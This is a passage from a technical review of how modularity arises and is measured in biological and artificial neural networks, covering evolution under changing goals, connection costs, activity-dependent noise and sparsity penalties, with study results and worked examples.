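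The team took every path from an input to an output, multiplied the absolute weights along it, and added up the products for each input–output pair. If the network has two separate halves, the totals for unrelated pairs should be low. In networks with one hidden layer, the totals for unrelated pairs were significantly lower than those for related pairs. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the test could not establish a difference, even though these networks gave the right answer for every combination of inputs. But the test ignores the signs of the weights, so these networks may have kept the two problems apart in a way it missed.

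Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks, first removing as many units as possible and then as many connections as possible. They retrained after each step and stopped when accuracy fell. In each layer, they grouped the remaining units by which later units they could reach, and joined groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections ran between them. On a task where the network had to name two digits shown side by side, this procedure gave two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

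Removing connections alone was not enough when several outputs needed the same intermediate result. Pruning then left the work of computing that result spread over too many units. The full method also had difficulties:

- Networks with fewer layers than the task has steps merged several steps into one module.
- The method recovered two sub-tasks less often when they shared many inputs, or when few outputs used their results.
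- On a harder task, the network had to read two digits and then compute three logical functions of them. The method usually found the three output modules, and deeper networks also had separate modules for the digits, but the middle layers often formed a single cluster.

The team also used different thresholds for the logical tasks and the digit tasks, so a researcher with an unfamiliar task would not know which to choose. The team found the modules in the pruned network, and repeated retraining may have created the separation instead of revealing one that already existed. The method is therefore better evidence about the structure of the task than about how the original network solved it.

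### Measuring information instead of weights

Because of the problems with signs and rescaling described earlier, some researchers have proposed defining modules by how much information passes between them instead of by connection strength. The usual starting point is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the activation of one part reveals about that of another:

$$I(B;C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b,c)\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}$$

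Here $P(b,c)$ is the probability that $B$ has the value $b$ while $C$ has the value $c$.

However, two parts of a network can share information without exchanging any. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 equally often, and units $B$ and $C$ each copy it. They always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, even if no signal can travel between them. The same happens whenever two parts can reconstruct the same features of the input. For example, one part might count the ducks in a picture while another counts the shadows. If ducks usually cast shadows, the two counts will be correlated even if the parts work independently.

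Subtracting the information that both parts could have received from the input does not help. In a network without random elements, the input determines every activation. Once the input is known, $B$ provides no further information about $C$, so the remainder is always zero, even if $C$ gets its value entirely from $B$.

One solution is to replace $B$'s activation with the value it had on another randomly chosen input, as in resample ablation, and see whether $C$ changes. The measure is 0 bits if $C$ reads only the input, since $C$ then stays the same, and 1 bit if $C$ copies $B$.

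The input has to stay fixed during this test. Suppose $C$ is 1 when $B$ differs from the input and 0 when they match. After the replacement, $C$ is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the value of $B$, so $B$ would seem to have no influence if we averaged over all inputs. But for any single input, $B$ determines $C$, and the measure is 1 bit.

Information is also hard to estimate for groups of units. Activations are continuous, so researchers usually sort them into ranges before counting how often each combination occurs, and the result depends on the ranges they choose. With ten ranges per unit, a group of ten units has ten billion possible combinations, far more than most datasets could cover. Finding the best partition would require repeating the estimate for many groups.

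Mutual information can still be useful as a training target. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), recurrent networks learned to separate two signals while a penalty reduced the information shared by two groups of neurons. Activity became clearly correlated within each group and weakly or negatively correlated between them. The groups also came to drive different outputs, with an average specialisation score of 0.173, compared with 0.021 without the penalty. But the score varied widely (standard deviation 0.151), so in some networks trained with the penalty, each group still contributed to both outputs even though the groups had separate patterns of activity.

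## Does evolution under changing goals produce modular networks?

Natural selection acts on what a network does, so a non-modular network should survive as easily as a modular one that works equally well. Biologists have therefore looked for conditions in which evolution would produce modules. One influential proposal is that modules evolve under modularly varying goals, meaning that an organism's goals keep changing but always combine the same sub-goals. Simulations support the idea, but the evidence from living bacteria is disputed, and an attempt to replicate the main neural network experiment failed.

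The proposal addresses the puzzle that simulated evolution with a single fixed goal almost always produces networks without modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because many possible mutations connect one module to another, and almost always at least one of them improves the network.

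### Logic circuits and an eight-pixel retina

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved two kinds of network. The first was a logic circuit made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both their inputs are 1. The computer mutated the wiring of a population of circuits and favoured those that gave the right answer most often. One goal was

$$(x\ \text{XOR}\ y)\ \text{AND}\ (w\ \text{XOR}\ z)$$

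where XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With this goal fixed, evolution typically produced compact circuits, such as one of 10 gates, with no separable parts. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a version with OR in place of AND. A typical circuit from these runs had 11 gates in three modules. Two of them each computed an XOR, and the third combined the results. After each switch, evolution only had to rewire a few connections to turn AND into OR or back.

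The second experiment used small neural networks with four layers. The input was a "retina" of black-and-white pixels, four wide and two high. Some patterns in each half counted as an object. The network had to report either whether both halves contained an object ("left AND right") or whether at least one did ("left OR right"). When the goal was always "left AND right", the networks did not become modular. When the two goals alternated, the networks developed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined their signals.

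This design makes it easy to switch between goals. Suppose each module sends a 1 if it detects an object and a 0 if not. The output unit computes AND if it responds only to totals above 1.5, and OR if it responds to totals above 0.5. A single mutation to its threshold could therefore switch the network from one function to the other without changing either module.

The modular neural networks also contained more bi-fans and diamonds (one unit feeding two others, which both feed a fourth) than random networks, and fewer of some other patterns. As with the motif counts described earlier, layering alone could produce some of the excess, unless the random networks had the same layers.

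A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that modularity depends on how goals change. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) evolved logic circuits in four neighbouring places, with some migration between them. When all four places had the same goal, the circuits had a normalised modularity score of 0.15, where 0 is the level of randomised networks. When each place had its own combination of the same sub-goals, the score was only 0.16, because each population became closely adapted to its own place.

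The team then wiped out one randomly chosen population every 100 generations and let migrants from neighbouring places compete to replace it. The score rose to 0.40. Modular circuits could adapt quickly to the empty place, often by recombining modules from two migrants. They won even though they needed an average of one more gate, which lowered their fitness by 0.05. In a version without recombination, the team traced the ancestors of the surviving circuits and found that 87 per cent of their moves were to places that had just been emptied, compared with 22 per cent expected by chance, so the successful lineages had experienced a series of changing goals.

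### Why changing goals can favour modules

The solvable model by Kashtan and colleagues shows how this can happen. A network turns a list of inputs $\mathbf v$ into a list of outputs $A\mathbf v$, where $A$ is a table of connection strengths $a_{ij}$. If the desired outputs are $\mathbf u$, its fitness is

$$F=F_0-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2-\lVert A\mathbf v-\mathbf u\rVert^2$$

The middle term is a small penalty on strong connections, and the last term penalises wrong outputs. The simplest example has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). A modular network can satisfy both goals by copying each input to the matching output.

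The first output is $a_{11}v_1+a_{12}v_2$, so goal 1 requires only that $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$. Both the modular solution (1, 0) and the mixed solution (0.5, 0.5) satisfy this. The penalty depends on the squares of the strengths, so it is $\varepsilon$ for the modular solution but only $0.5\varepsilon$ for the mixed one. Evolution under a fixed goal therefore ends up with the mixed solution. Goal 2 requires $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$, and the solution with the smallest penalty, (0.5, −0.5), is also mixed.

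Only (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. Suppose the strengths start at (0.2, 0.4). Under goal 1, selection quickly raises both by 0.2, to (0.4, 0.6), where the output is correct. After the switch to goal 2, it raises the first and lowers the second, each by 0.6, which gives (1, 0). From then on, the network gives the correct output after every switch, and only the small cost term pulls it away from the modular solution.

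The model also explains why evolution under changing goals can be faster. With a fixed goal, selection quickly corrects a wrong output, but once the output is right, only the cost term moves the network towards the best solution. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this second stage is about 200 times slower than the first. When the goals alternate quickly, errors push the strengths towards (1, 0) from every direction, about 100 times faster than in the second stage. If the goals stop changing, the network drifts back to a mixed solution over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

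The same holds in larger networks. In an example with three inputs and three outputs, the modular solution has a penalty of $5\varepsilon$, compared with $3.7\varepsilon$ for the best solution to one fixed goal, but switching between goals still leads to the modular one. The goals must share a solution for this to happen. Two randomly chosen goals usually don't, and the network then evolves to a compromise that satisfies neither. If they share a non-modular solution, the network evolves to that just as quickly. Changing goals therefore produce a modular network only if the goals themselves have a modular structure.

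The model's two goals together allow only one solution, which leaves out the possibility of a non-modular network that handles both just as well. But real neural networks can usually solve a problem in many ways, and one could in principle switch easily between "left AND right" and "left OR right" without having a module for each half of the retina.

### Bacteria from changing habitats

If the theory applies in nature, bacteria from variable habitats should have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from constant ones. Parter and colleagues reported this pattern in 117 species, which they sorted into six classes from host-dependent bacteria (most constant habitat) to soil bacteria (most variable). The correlation between normalised modularity and habitat variability was 0.63.

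Bacteria from variable habitats also have larger networks, which could affect the score. The correlation was 0.59 when the team reduced every network to 60 metabolites, but only 0.24 when they controlled for network size statistically. The classes were also uneven, with 105 of the species in three classes and only three species from soil. The result therefore depends mostly on the contrast between the 35 host-dependent bacteria and species that also live elsewhere or in several kinds of environment.

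Comparing *E. coli* with *Buchnera* shows how a constant habitat might make metabolism less modular. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, and each produces a substance called AICAR. Separate pathways are useful because *E. coli* sometimes gets histidine or purines from its surroundings and then needs only one pathway. *Buchnera* supplies its aphid hosts with amino acids, so it makes histidine all the time. Its purine pathway has come to rely on the steady supply of AICAR this produces, so the two pathways have partly merged.

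But the correlation disappeared when Takemoto used an updated database of reactions, falling from 0.31 with the old data to −0.03 with the new. These are rank correlations, and Takemoto also drew the links between metabolites slightly differently, so the 0.31 needn't match the original 0.63. In bacteria from variable habitats, more of the links added by the update joined metabolites already in the network, which tended to blur its modules. In host-dependent bacteria, the update more often added whole new pathways, which can form modules of their own.

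Takemoto then compared 383 species by their growth conditions. Bacteria that need oxygen had slightly less modular networks than the others, as did those that live at very high temperatures. Zhou and Nakhleh, who studied a wider range of organisms, also found a link with growth conditions but none with habitat variability.

These results remove the main evidence from living cells for the theory, but they do not refute it. The theory requires goals that change in a modular way, whereas the six classes only rank habitats by how variable they are. Takemoto acknowledges that the classes may not rank variability well. A better test would have to identify which metabolic tasks change independently in each habitat.

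### A failed replication

In 2022, a team of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment. Their networks did not become modular under either the fixed goal or the alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the way parents were selected did not change this result.

This was not an exact replication, because the team used a simpler method of choosing which networks reproduced. They doubted that this would matter if the effect is as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested. The original experiment also had several separate populations and copied the 50 best networks from each to all the others every 10 generations. The team did not attempt the logic circuit experiment, so their replication does not affect that experiment's result.

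The team suggested that the regular switching might be the problem. If the goal alternates between the same two options thousands of times, evolution can favour networks that need few mutations to make that particular switch. A tangled network might happen to need even fewer than a modular one, but it would have no advantage if the next goal were unfamiliar. They proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-tasks, and never repeating one. They also recognised a simpler possibility, that their version of evolution could not find the modular solutions at all.

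An earlier experiment makes the first explanation less convincing. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that changing goals made networks more modular on the same retina task, but the effect was strong only when the goals changed quickly enough. Since fast switching can produce modules in some versions of the experiment, the 2022 failure may come from a detail of the method. There seems to be no later exact replication that would settle the matter.

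One such detail might be how connection strengths mutate. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply it by a random number. Under multiplication, connections that become weak tend to stay weak. For example, multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives only 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51. When particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs, multiplicative mutations led to modular networks and additive ones did not.

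Gene networks can also fail to become modular when their targets alternate. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites evolved in response to each other, so the pattern of gene activity that selection favoured kept changing. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. It also did not increase when only half of the genes were involved in the coevolution and the rest were under no selection to change.

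### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues mainly tested another explanation, which does not require changing goals. An animal has to grow and maintain its nerve fibres and supply energy to send signals along them. If selection therefore favours networks with fewer or shorter connections, modules might appear as a side effect.

They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task with "left AND right" as a fixed goal. In half of the runs, selection considered only the number of correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance still mattered more, because selection took the cost into account only 25 per cent of the time. These are the results for 50 runs of each kind:

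| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate nodes that solve the left and right sub-tasks perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

The last row is evidence of functional modularity because it concerns what the nodes compute. These scores are not normalised, so they cannot be compared directly with those for the logic circuits.

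Clune and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so the result did not come just from having a second objective. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks either. The results were similar to the original ones when the cost was the number of connections instead of their length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled so that pixels from the same side were no longer next to each other.

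The modular networks also adapted faster to a new goal. After a switch from "left AND right" to "left OR right", they typically needed 3 generations to reach perfect performance, compared with 65 for networks that evolved without the cost. After the reverse switch, they needed 12 generations instead of 222.5. Part of this advantage may come from the cost, which still applied after the switch and kept the networks small, so they had fewer connections to adjust.

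A connection cost raised modularity even on a task that could not be divided into parts, though not to the level seen on the original task. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. Clusters in a network's wiring may therefore result from a connection cost rather than from separate parts of its task.

### One network with several jobs

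Some biological networks seem modular although the demands on them hardly change. One example is the group of genes that sets the front and back of each body segment in flies and other insects. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) doubt that continuing changes in the demands on a fly's segments keep this network independent of others. They propose instead that modules evolve when the same network has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body.

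The simulated networks had ten genes, each either on or off. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of activity. For the next 1,500, it favoured those that could also settle into a second pattern from a different starting state. Five of the genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

Connections between the two groups tend to cause problems. If a gene that should stay on depends on one that switches off, it may switch off too. If a gene that should switch depends mainly on genes that never change, it may fail to switch. Selection therefore removes many of these connections, and the two groups become modules. In most of the 200 populations, modularity rose after selection for the second pattern began. In one example, the best network's normalised modularity score rose from −0.1 to 0.7.

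The controls support this explanation. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only the first pattern, when there was no selection, or when all ten genes had to switch. In the last case, the networks still learned both patterns, but there were no longer two groups to keep apart. Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups made the networks even more modular.

Modularity then made some new patterns easier to evolve. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner selected networks for three patterns and then added a fourth, which combined the first half of one existing pattern with the second half of another. Networks evolved this pattern much faster than a randomly chosen pattern. Reusing old parts is common in evolution. For example, the genes that pattern an insect's wing also help place the eyespots on butterfly wings.

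### Which explanations are compatible?

When Clune and colleagues combined changing goals with a connection cost, networks became more modular than with a connection cost alone. They suggest that a connection cost could produce the first modules, and selection for rapid adaptation could then favour more of them.

In the solvable model described earlier, by contrast, the penalty makes networks less modular because it depends on the squares of the connection strengths. It favours strengths of (0.5, 0.5), whose squares add up to 0.5, over (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1. If the penalty counted connections instead, it would favour (1, 0), which needs only one. A penalty can therefore favour or discourage modules depending on its form, which also matters for networks trained by gradient descent.

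Sparse networks get higher raw modularity scores by chance, although sparseness alone does not account for modularity. In Espinosa-Soto's *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), random networks of ten nodes had an average score of 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. The same effect could explain some of the difference in scores between Clune and colleagues' networks with and without a connection cost. Chance is less likely to explain why nodes that solved the left and right sub-tasks appeared only in the networks with a connection cost.

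Espinosa-Soto therefore compared networks with randomised versions that had the same number of connections. All 12 published networks of genes that control development in plants and animals were more modular than their randomised versions, by 0.4 to 11.3 standard deviations, so having few connections would not by itself explain their modularity.

In further simulations, Espinosa-Soto varied how easily networks gained connections while selecting them to produce two activity patterns. The score measured how well connections stayed within the two expected groups of genes, in standard deviations from the random average. In networks with about 30 of the 100 possible connections, it rose from −0.14 to 2.57 after selection for the second pattern. In networks with about 70, it rose from 0.07 to 1.29. Modules evolved even without sparse wiring, but sparse wiring strengthened the effect.

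Changing goals and specialisation are also compatible explanations for modularity, and can be hard to tell apart in nature. Both make connections harmful when they tie together parts that need to change separately. Under changing goals, those parts change through mutations over many generations, whereas specialisation requires one network to produce several patterns without any change to its genes. A bacterium in a variable habitat may face both demands, since it can switch genes on and off in response to its surroundings while its descendants adapt. Even a reliable correlation between habitat and modularity would therefore not show which process was responsible.

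An experiment could distinguish between them by keeping the environment constant. In the solvable model, modules decay once the goal stops changing. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulations, modules lasted for at least 10,000 further generations because the network still had to produce both patterns.

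## What makes networks trained by gradient descent modular?

Evolution selects among many networks, so after a change of goal, a network that needs only a few mutations to adapt can displace one that needs many. Gradient descent adjusts a single network to lower its current loss, so it does not favor networks that are easy to change later. Researchers can still imitate some evolutionary pressures by adding a connection penalty to the loss or noise to the network's activations. Both have produced modules in controlled experiments, but the evidence that changing goals does so is weaker.

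### Changing goals

Part of the argument that changing goals produce modularity applies even without a population. In the solvable model by Kashtan and colleagues, selection moves the connection strengths in the direction that improves fitness fastest, just as gradient descent moves them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Alternating the model's two goals should therefore lead gradient descent to the modular solution too, at least in a network that small.

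The safety researchers whose retina replication failed proposed a test for larger networks. The network receives an image of two handwritten digits side by side, with values $x$ and $y$, and must output $ax+by$. Every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the researcher draws new values of $a$ and $b$. The network does not receive these values and can adapt to them only through the loss. Each goal is a new combination of the same two sub-goals, so the network cannot adapt to one particular switch between goals.

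A reader of the proposal tried a small version. Some networks learned $x+y$ for 100 epochs. For others, $a$ and $b$ were random whole numbers between −8 and 8, excluding zero, and changed every 10 epochs, except that both were 1 for the last 10. The reader then replaced one digit, kept the other, and compared the activations before ($v$) and after ($w$):

$$\frac{\lVert v-w\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}}$$

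If each digit had its own part of the network, many activations would stay the same and the score should be low. The score averaged 0.68 under the fixed goal and 0.55 under varying goals, with roughly four runs of each.

This is weak evidence even apart from the number of runs. Training under varying goals failed completely once or twice, and the average excludes those runs. The networks saw only nine random goals before the final stage. That stage gave both groups the same task, but it may have weakened any modules, since Lorenz and colleagues report that modularity declines once goals stop varying.

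A bigger problem is that the measure can give the same score to a network that keeps the digits in separate units and one that mixes them. Suppose the first network has two units with activations $x$ and $y$, and the second has units with $x+y$ and $x-y$. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ changes from 1 to −1, the first network's activations go from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and the second's from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Both networks score 1.41. The lower score under varying goals could also have a cause other than modularity, such as a larger constant part in the activations.

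Nor do the goals require separate units, because

$$ax+by=\frac{a+b}{2}\,(x+y)+\frac{a-b}{2}\,(x-y)$$

A network that computes the sum and the difference of the digits can therefore adapt to any $a$ and $b$ by changing two output weights.

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) describes a larger experiment, with two alternating goals instead of random ones. The researchers trained a convolutional network to detect airplanes in colour photographs in one epoch and trucks in the next. They turned the network's channels into a graph and searched for the partition with the highest modularity score, Q. The score was 0.204 under alternating goals, 0.187 for a network trained only on airplanes, and 0.142 on average for ten untrained networks.

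The alternating goals may not explain the whole difference in modularity. The researchers also multiplied every filter weight by 0.99 each time they switched goals, but not in the network with a fixed goal. This alone would halve a weight in about 69 epochs. They report that shrinking the weights without changing the goal also raised modularity, though by less. Each of the two trained scores comes from a single run, and neither was compared with a score for shuffled weights. The goals also share only general features such as edges and curves, while the theory requires them to share clearly defined sub-goals. Nobody seems to have published a larger test of randomly drawn goals.

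Changing goals might fail under gradient descent because the network overwrites what it learned for the previous goal. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied when this happens. Their network has several tables of weights $W_p$, each with a gate $c_p$ that sets how much it contributes to the output:

$$\text{output}=\sum_p c_p\,W_p\,\mathbf{x}$$

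Gradient descent changes both the weights and the gates. The change in each table of weights $W_p$ is proportional to its gate $c_p$, so the weights don't change while the gate is closed. A gate also opens faster when its weights already suit the current task. These two effects reinforce each other, and when training alternated between two tasks, each table of weights came to handle one of them.

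This worked when the gates could change about 43 times as fast as the weights, and when penalties kept the gates positive and limited in size. Without those conditions, both tables relearned the current task after every switch. The separate tables were part of the design, but fully connected linear networks also developed modules when their second layer had its own learning rate and penalty. Changing goals can therefore produce modules under gradient descent if some part of the network adapts quickly enough to keep the rest from relearning each task. In the digit-pair test, the output weights would have to adapt this quickly, but ordinary training does not make them adapt faster than the other weights.

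### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are noisy, and the noise tends to increase with their firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether such noise makes artificial networks modular. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output had to be a different nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal network would have four separate channels. During training, they added noise with variance $\sigma^2|h|^\alpha$ to each activation $h$. The noise is additive (the same size for every activation) if $\alpha$ is 0, resembles the noise in real neurons if $\alpha$ is 1, and is multiplicative if $\alpha$ is 2.

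The networks did not separate the four functions without noise or with additive noise. They did with either kind of noise that grows with activity. In a network with one hidden layer, noise raises the expected squared error by

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{j,i}W_{ji}^2\,|h_i|^\alpha$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $j$. With additive noise, the activations drop out and only the sum of the squared weights remains. Training with additive noise therefore has the same effect as the ordinary L2 penalty on weights.

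A small example shows why that penalty doesn't discourage mixing. Suppose a network has to pass on two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. It can use separate units for $x$ and $y$, or mixed units for $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, with outgoing weights that undo the mixing. Each unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both designs. These are the average errors that noise adds, as multiples of $\sigma^2$:

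| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplicative, activations of either sign | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative, activations never negative | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Multiplicative noise alone does not make mixing increase the error, because mixing leaves the total squared activity unchanged. The last row applies when activations cannot be negative, as with the ReLU function. Each unit then needs a constant offset to keep its signal from going below zero. The mixed signals go down to −1.41, while $x$ and $y$ go down only to −1, so the mixed units need larger offsets and are more active. As a result, mixing increases the error by 75 per cent. A network with more units could avoid the offsets by using a pair of units with opposite signs for each signal, and mixing would again add no error. Mixing therefore does not always increase the error, even when activations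 cannot be negative.

The experiments fit this account. A linear network without offsets stayed mixed even with multiplicative noise. Qian and colleagues have only an approximate analysis of nonlinear networks, so the main evidence for those comes from training them. They used a "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative values to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero.

To count the modules in a layer, they looked for groups of units that draw on the same inputs. They treated the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights as a vector, scaled it to length 1, and measured the similarity between every pair of vectors. They then calculated the eigenvalues of the table $L$ from spectral clustering, using these similarities (including each unit's similarity to itself, which is 1) as the edge strengths. If two of four units receive only the first input and the other two receive only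 the second, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the two zeros correspond to the two modules. If all four units receive both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the single zero corresponds to one module. The values are less exact in a trained network, so the number of modules is the number of eigenvalues before the largest jump. On the four-function task, a clear jump after the fourth eigenvalue appeared only with noise that grew with activity.

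Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation of the unit it comes from. This also produced four modules, but an L2 penalty did not. The networks were less modular when the units used tanh or sigmoid functions, which level off for large inputs. Dropout produced modules too. If each unit has a probability $p$ of switching off, the variance of the noise is about $ph^2$, so dropout is close to multiplicative noise. Along with the near-copies that dropout creates, this may help explain why dropout made the digit readers of Filan and his colleagues more clusterable.

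The penalty also worked when the task required some mixing. In one version, the network had to combine two of the inputs before applying the four functions. The first layer then had three modules, one of which handled both inputs, and later layers had four. When the network had to combine two of the functions' results instead, it kept four modules until the last layer.

There are two main limits. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the network less accurate, at least in small networks. The networks also needed enough data to learn which inputs were irrelevant to which outputs, and the amount grew exponentially with the number of functions, which is a serious obstacle for tasks with many independent parts. The team estimated that if one function needed 10 examples, a network that had to learn the separation between four functions would need around 40,000 ($4 \times 10^4$), while one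 given the separation in advance would need about 10.

In another experiment, they built a network with modules and trained it on a function of two inputs, using examples from only two opposite quarters of a disc. In most runs, this network also gave the right answers in the other two quarters, although two or three of 20 runs found a different function that fitted the training data equally well. A fully connected network could have represented the right solution but did much worse outside the training data, which shows that gradient descent does not necessarily find a modular solution when one is available.

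### Penalties on connections

An L2 penalty, like the squared penalty in the solvable model, favours taking a signal from two units with weights of 0.5 over taking it from one unit with a weight of 1. An L1 penalty is the same for both, but if one source is slightly more useful, it favours using that source alone. A penalty on the square roots of the weights favours a single source even when both are equally useful, because the square roots add up to 1.41 for two sources and 1 for one.

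*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, by Shi, Ouyang and Qian, tests all three penalties. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units received two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and learned five rules at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The rules had separate outputs but shared all the hidden layers.

After training, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured the change in the output for every rule. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that affected the output most, leaving out any with almost no effect. They then deleted all the other weights and tested the network again. Without a penalty, the selected weights did not fully perform their own rule. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, far fewer weights performed their own rule almost as well as the full network, but did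 worse on the other rules. The penalty on square roots gave similar results, while the L2 penalty left larger sets of weights that were less accurate.

They also measured how far each selected weight specialised in one rule. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, its score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. The overall score, $M$, is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting for more. After 5,000 epochs, with 30 runs per condition, the median $M$ for the weights into the last hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty, which is the score of a weight that matters equally for about 2.4 rules. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, it was 0.883, which corresponds to about 1.1 rules.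 Specialisation remained much weaker in the first layer.

Part of the increase may come from the output weights. If the penalty leaves a unit in the last hidden layer with connections to only one rule's outputs, every weight into that unit can affect only that rule. $M$ would then be high there even if the earlier layers shared most of their computation across rules. The layers may also differ because later layers represent the tasks in a form that is easier to separate, as Shi and colleagues suggest.

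They also joined the selected parts, so that the part for addition computed $a+b$ and the part for multiplication multiplied the result by $a$. With penalties of strength 5 and 10, the joined parts computed $a(a+b)$ at least as accurately as the full network, without further training. This result is good evidence that the parts perform their own jobs. But the researchers converted the first part's output into ordinary input for the second, so the test does not show that the original network combined its parts this way. The joined parts also worked fairly well without a penalty, though they were much larger.

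The rules were simple and the researchers knew them in advance. A small transformer trained on the same rules also had selective sets of weights, but their selectivity varied between rules.

Connection costs can also separate functions in networks that learn by trial and error. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes agents that learned navigation tasks under increasing connection costs. Separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement appeared consistently in two of the three environments. As the cost rose further, the networks used less and less of their input, until they used only information about the goal. Beyond a certain point, their performance collapsed.

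A connection penalty can also depend on distance, just as the resources a nerve fibre needs depend on its length. In *Growing Brains*, recurrent networks trained with such a penalty developed groups of units that were close together, connected to one another and similar in function. However, a distance penalty alone may not be enough. Béna and Goodman point out that two other studies of networks laid out in space needed a further regularisation or optimisation technique before modules appeared.

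### Many tasks in a small network

Brains have to save energy as well as perform tasks, so it is hard to tell from brains alone which of these pressures produces modules. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and studies language models, which face no such energy limit. Smaller networks allow a more direct test because researchers can vary the number of tasks.

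Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks and found clusters of units that were active in similar sets of tasks. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, used the same set-up but calculated Q from the connections between units. In networks of 64 units, Q had no clear relationship to the number of tasks. In networks of 25 and 16 units, Q increased with the number of tasks. Wu and Gu suggest that small networks become modular so that they can reuse their limited circuits. But the smaller networks were also the ones that struggled to learn the tasks, so the modules did not make up for the lack of capacity.

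They also tried growing the network during training. One group of networks began with 84 units and no connections, and gained 10 connections every 500 batches of examples until there were 800. Another group had all 800 connections from the start. The growing networks ended with a higher Q under every rule for placing the connections. The comparison is fair in that both groups ended with the same number of connections, but in the growing networks, connections added early had longer to become strong. Uneven strengths might raise Q regardless of which connections are strong, so a comparison with shuffled weights would be useful.

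In a larger study, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), Wu, Deng and colleagues compared networks that learned one task, several tasks at once, or several tasks one after another. Learning several tasks increased modularity, especially when there were more tasks than the network could represent well. Adding tasks in sequence increased it most, and those networks continued to perform well after the researchers removed selected connections. This resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation, in which a gene network becomes modular because it has to produce several patterns.

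Task demand may not be the only explanation, though. Units that connect only to themselves can also learn the 20 tasks used by Yang and colleagues, so those tasks do not require groups of interacting units. Clusters of units with similar activity can arise because the units share inputs. Limited capacity can also make tasks share weights instead of using separate ones. In the experiments by Csordás and colleagues, a series of digit-reading tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones. A small network might have clusters of strong connections, each used by several tasks.

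### Why the measures can disagree

These studies use different definitions of modularity, which can give opposite answers for the same network. Take two networks that both turn inputs $x$ and $y$ into outputs $x+y$ and $x-y$. One has hidden units for $x$ and $y$ and combines them at the end. The other computes $x+y$ and $x-y$ in its hidden units and passes each to one output. All the weights are 1 or −1. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and vary equally around zero, the scores are:

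| Measure | Combines late | Combines early |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hidden activations when $x=1$ and $y$ goes from 1 to −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Highest Q for the whole graph | 0.17 | 0.17 |
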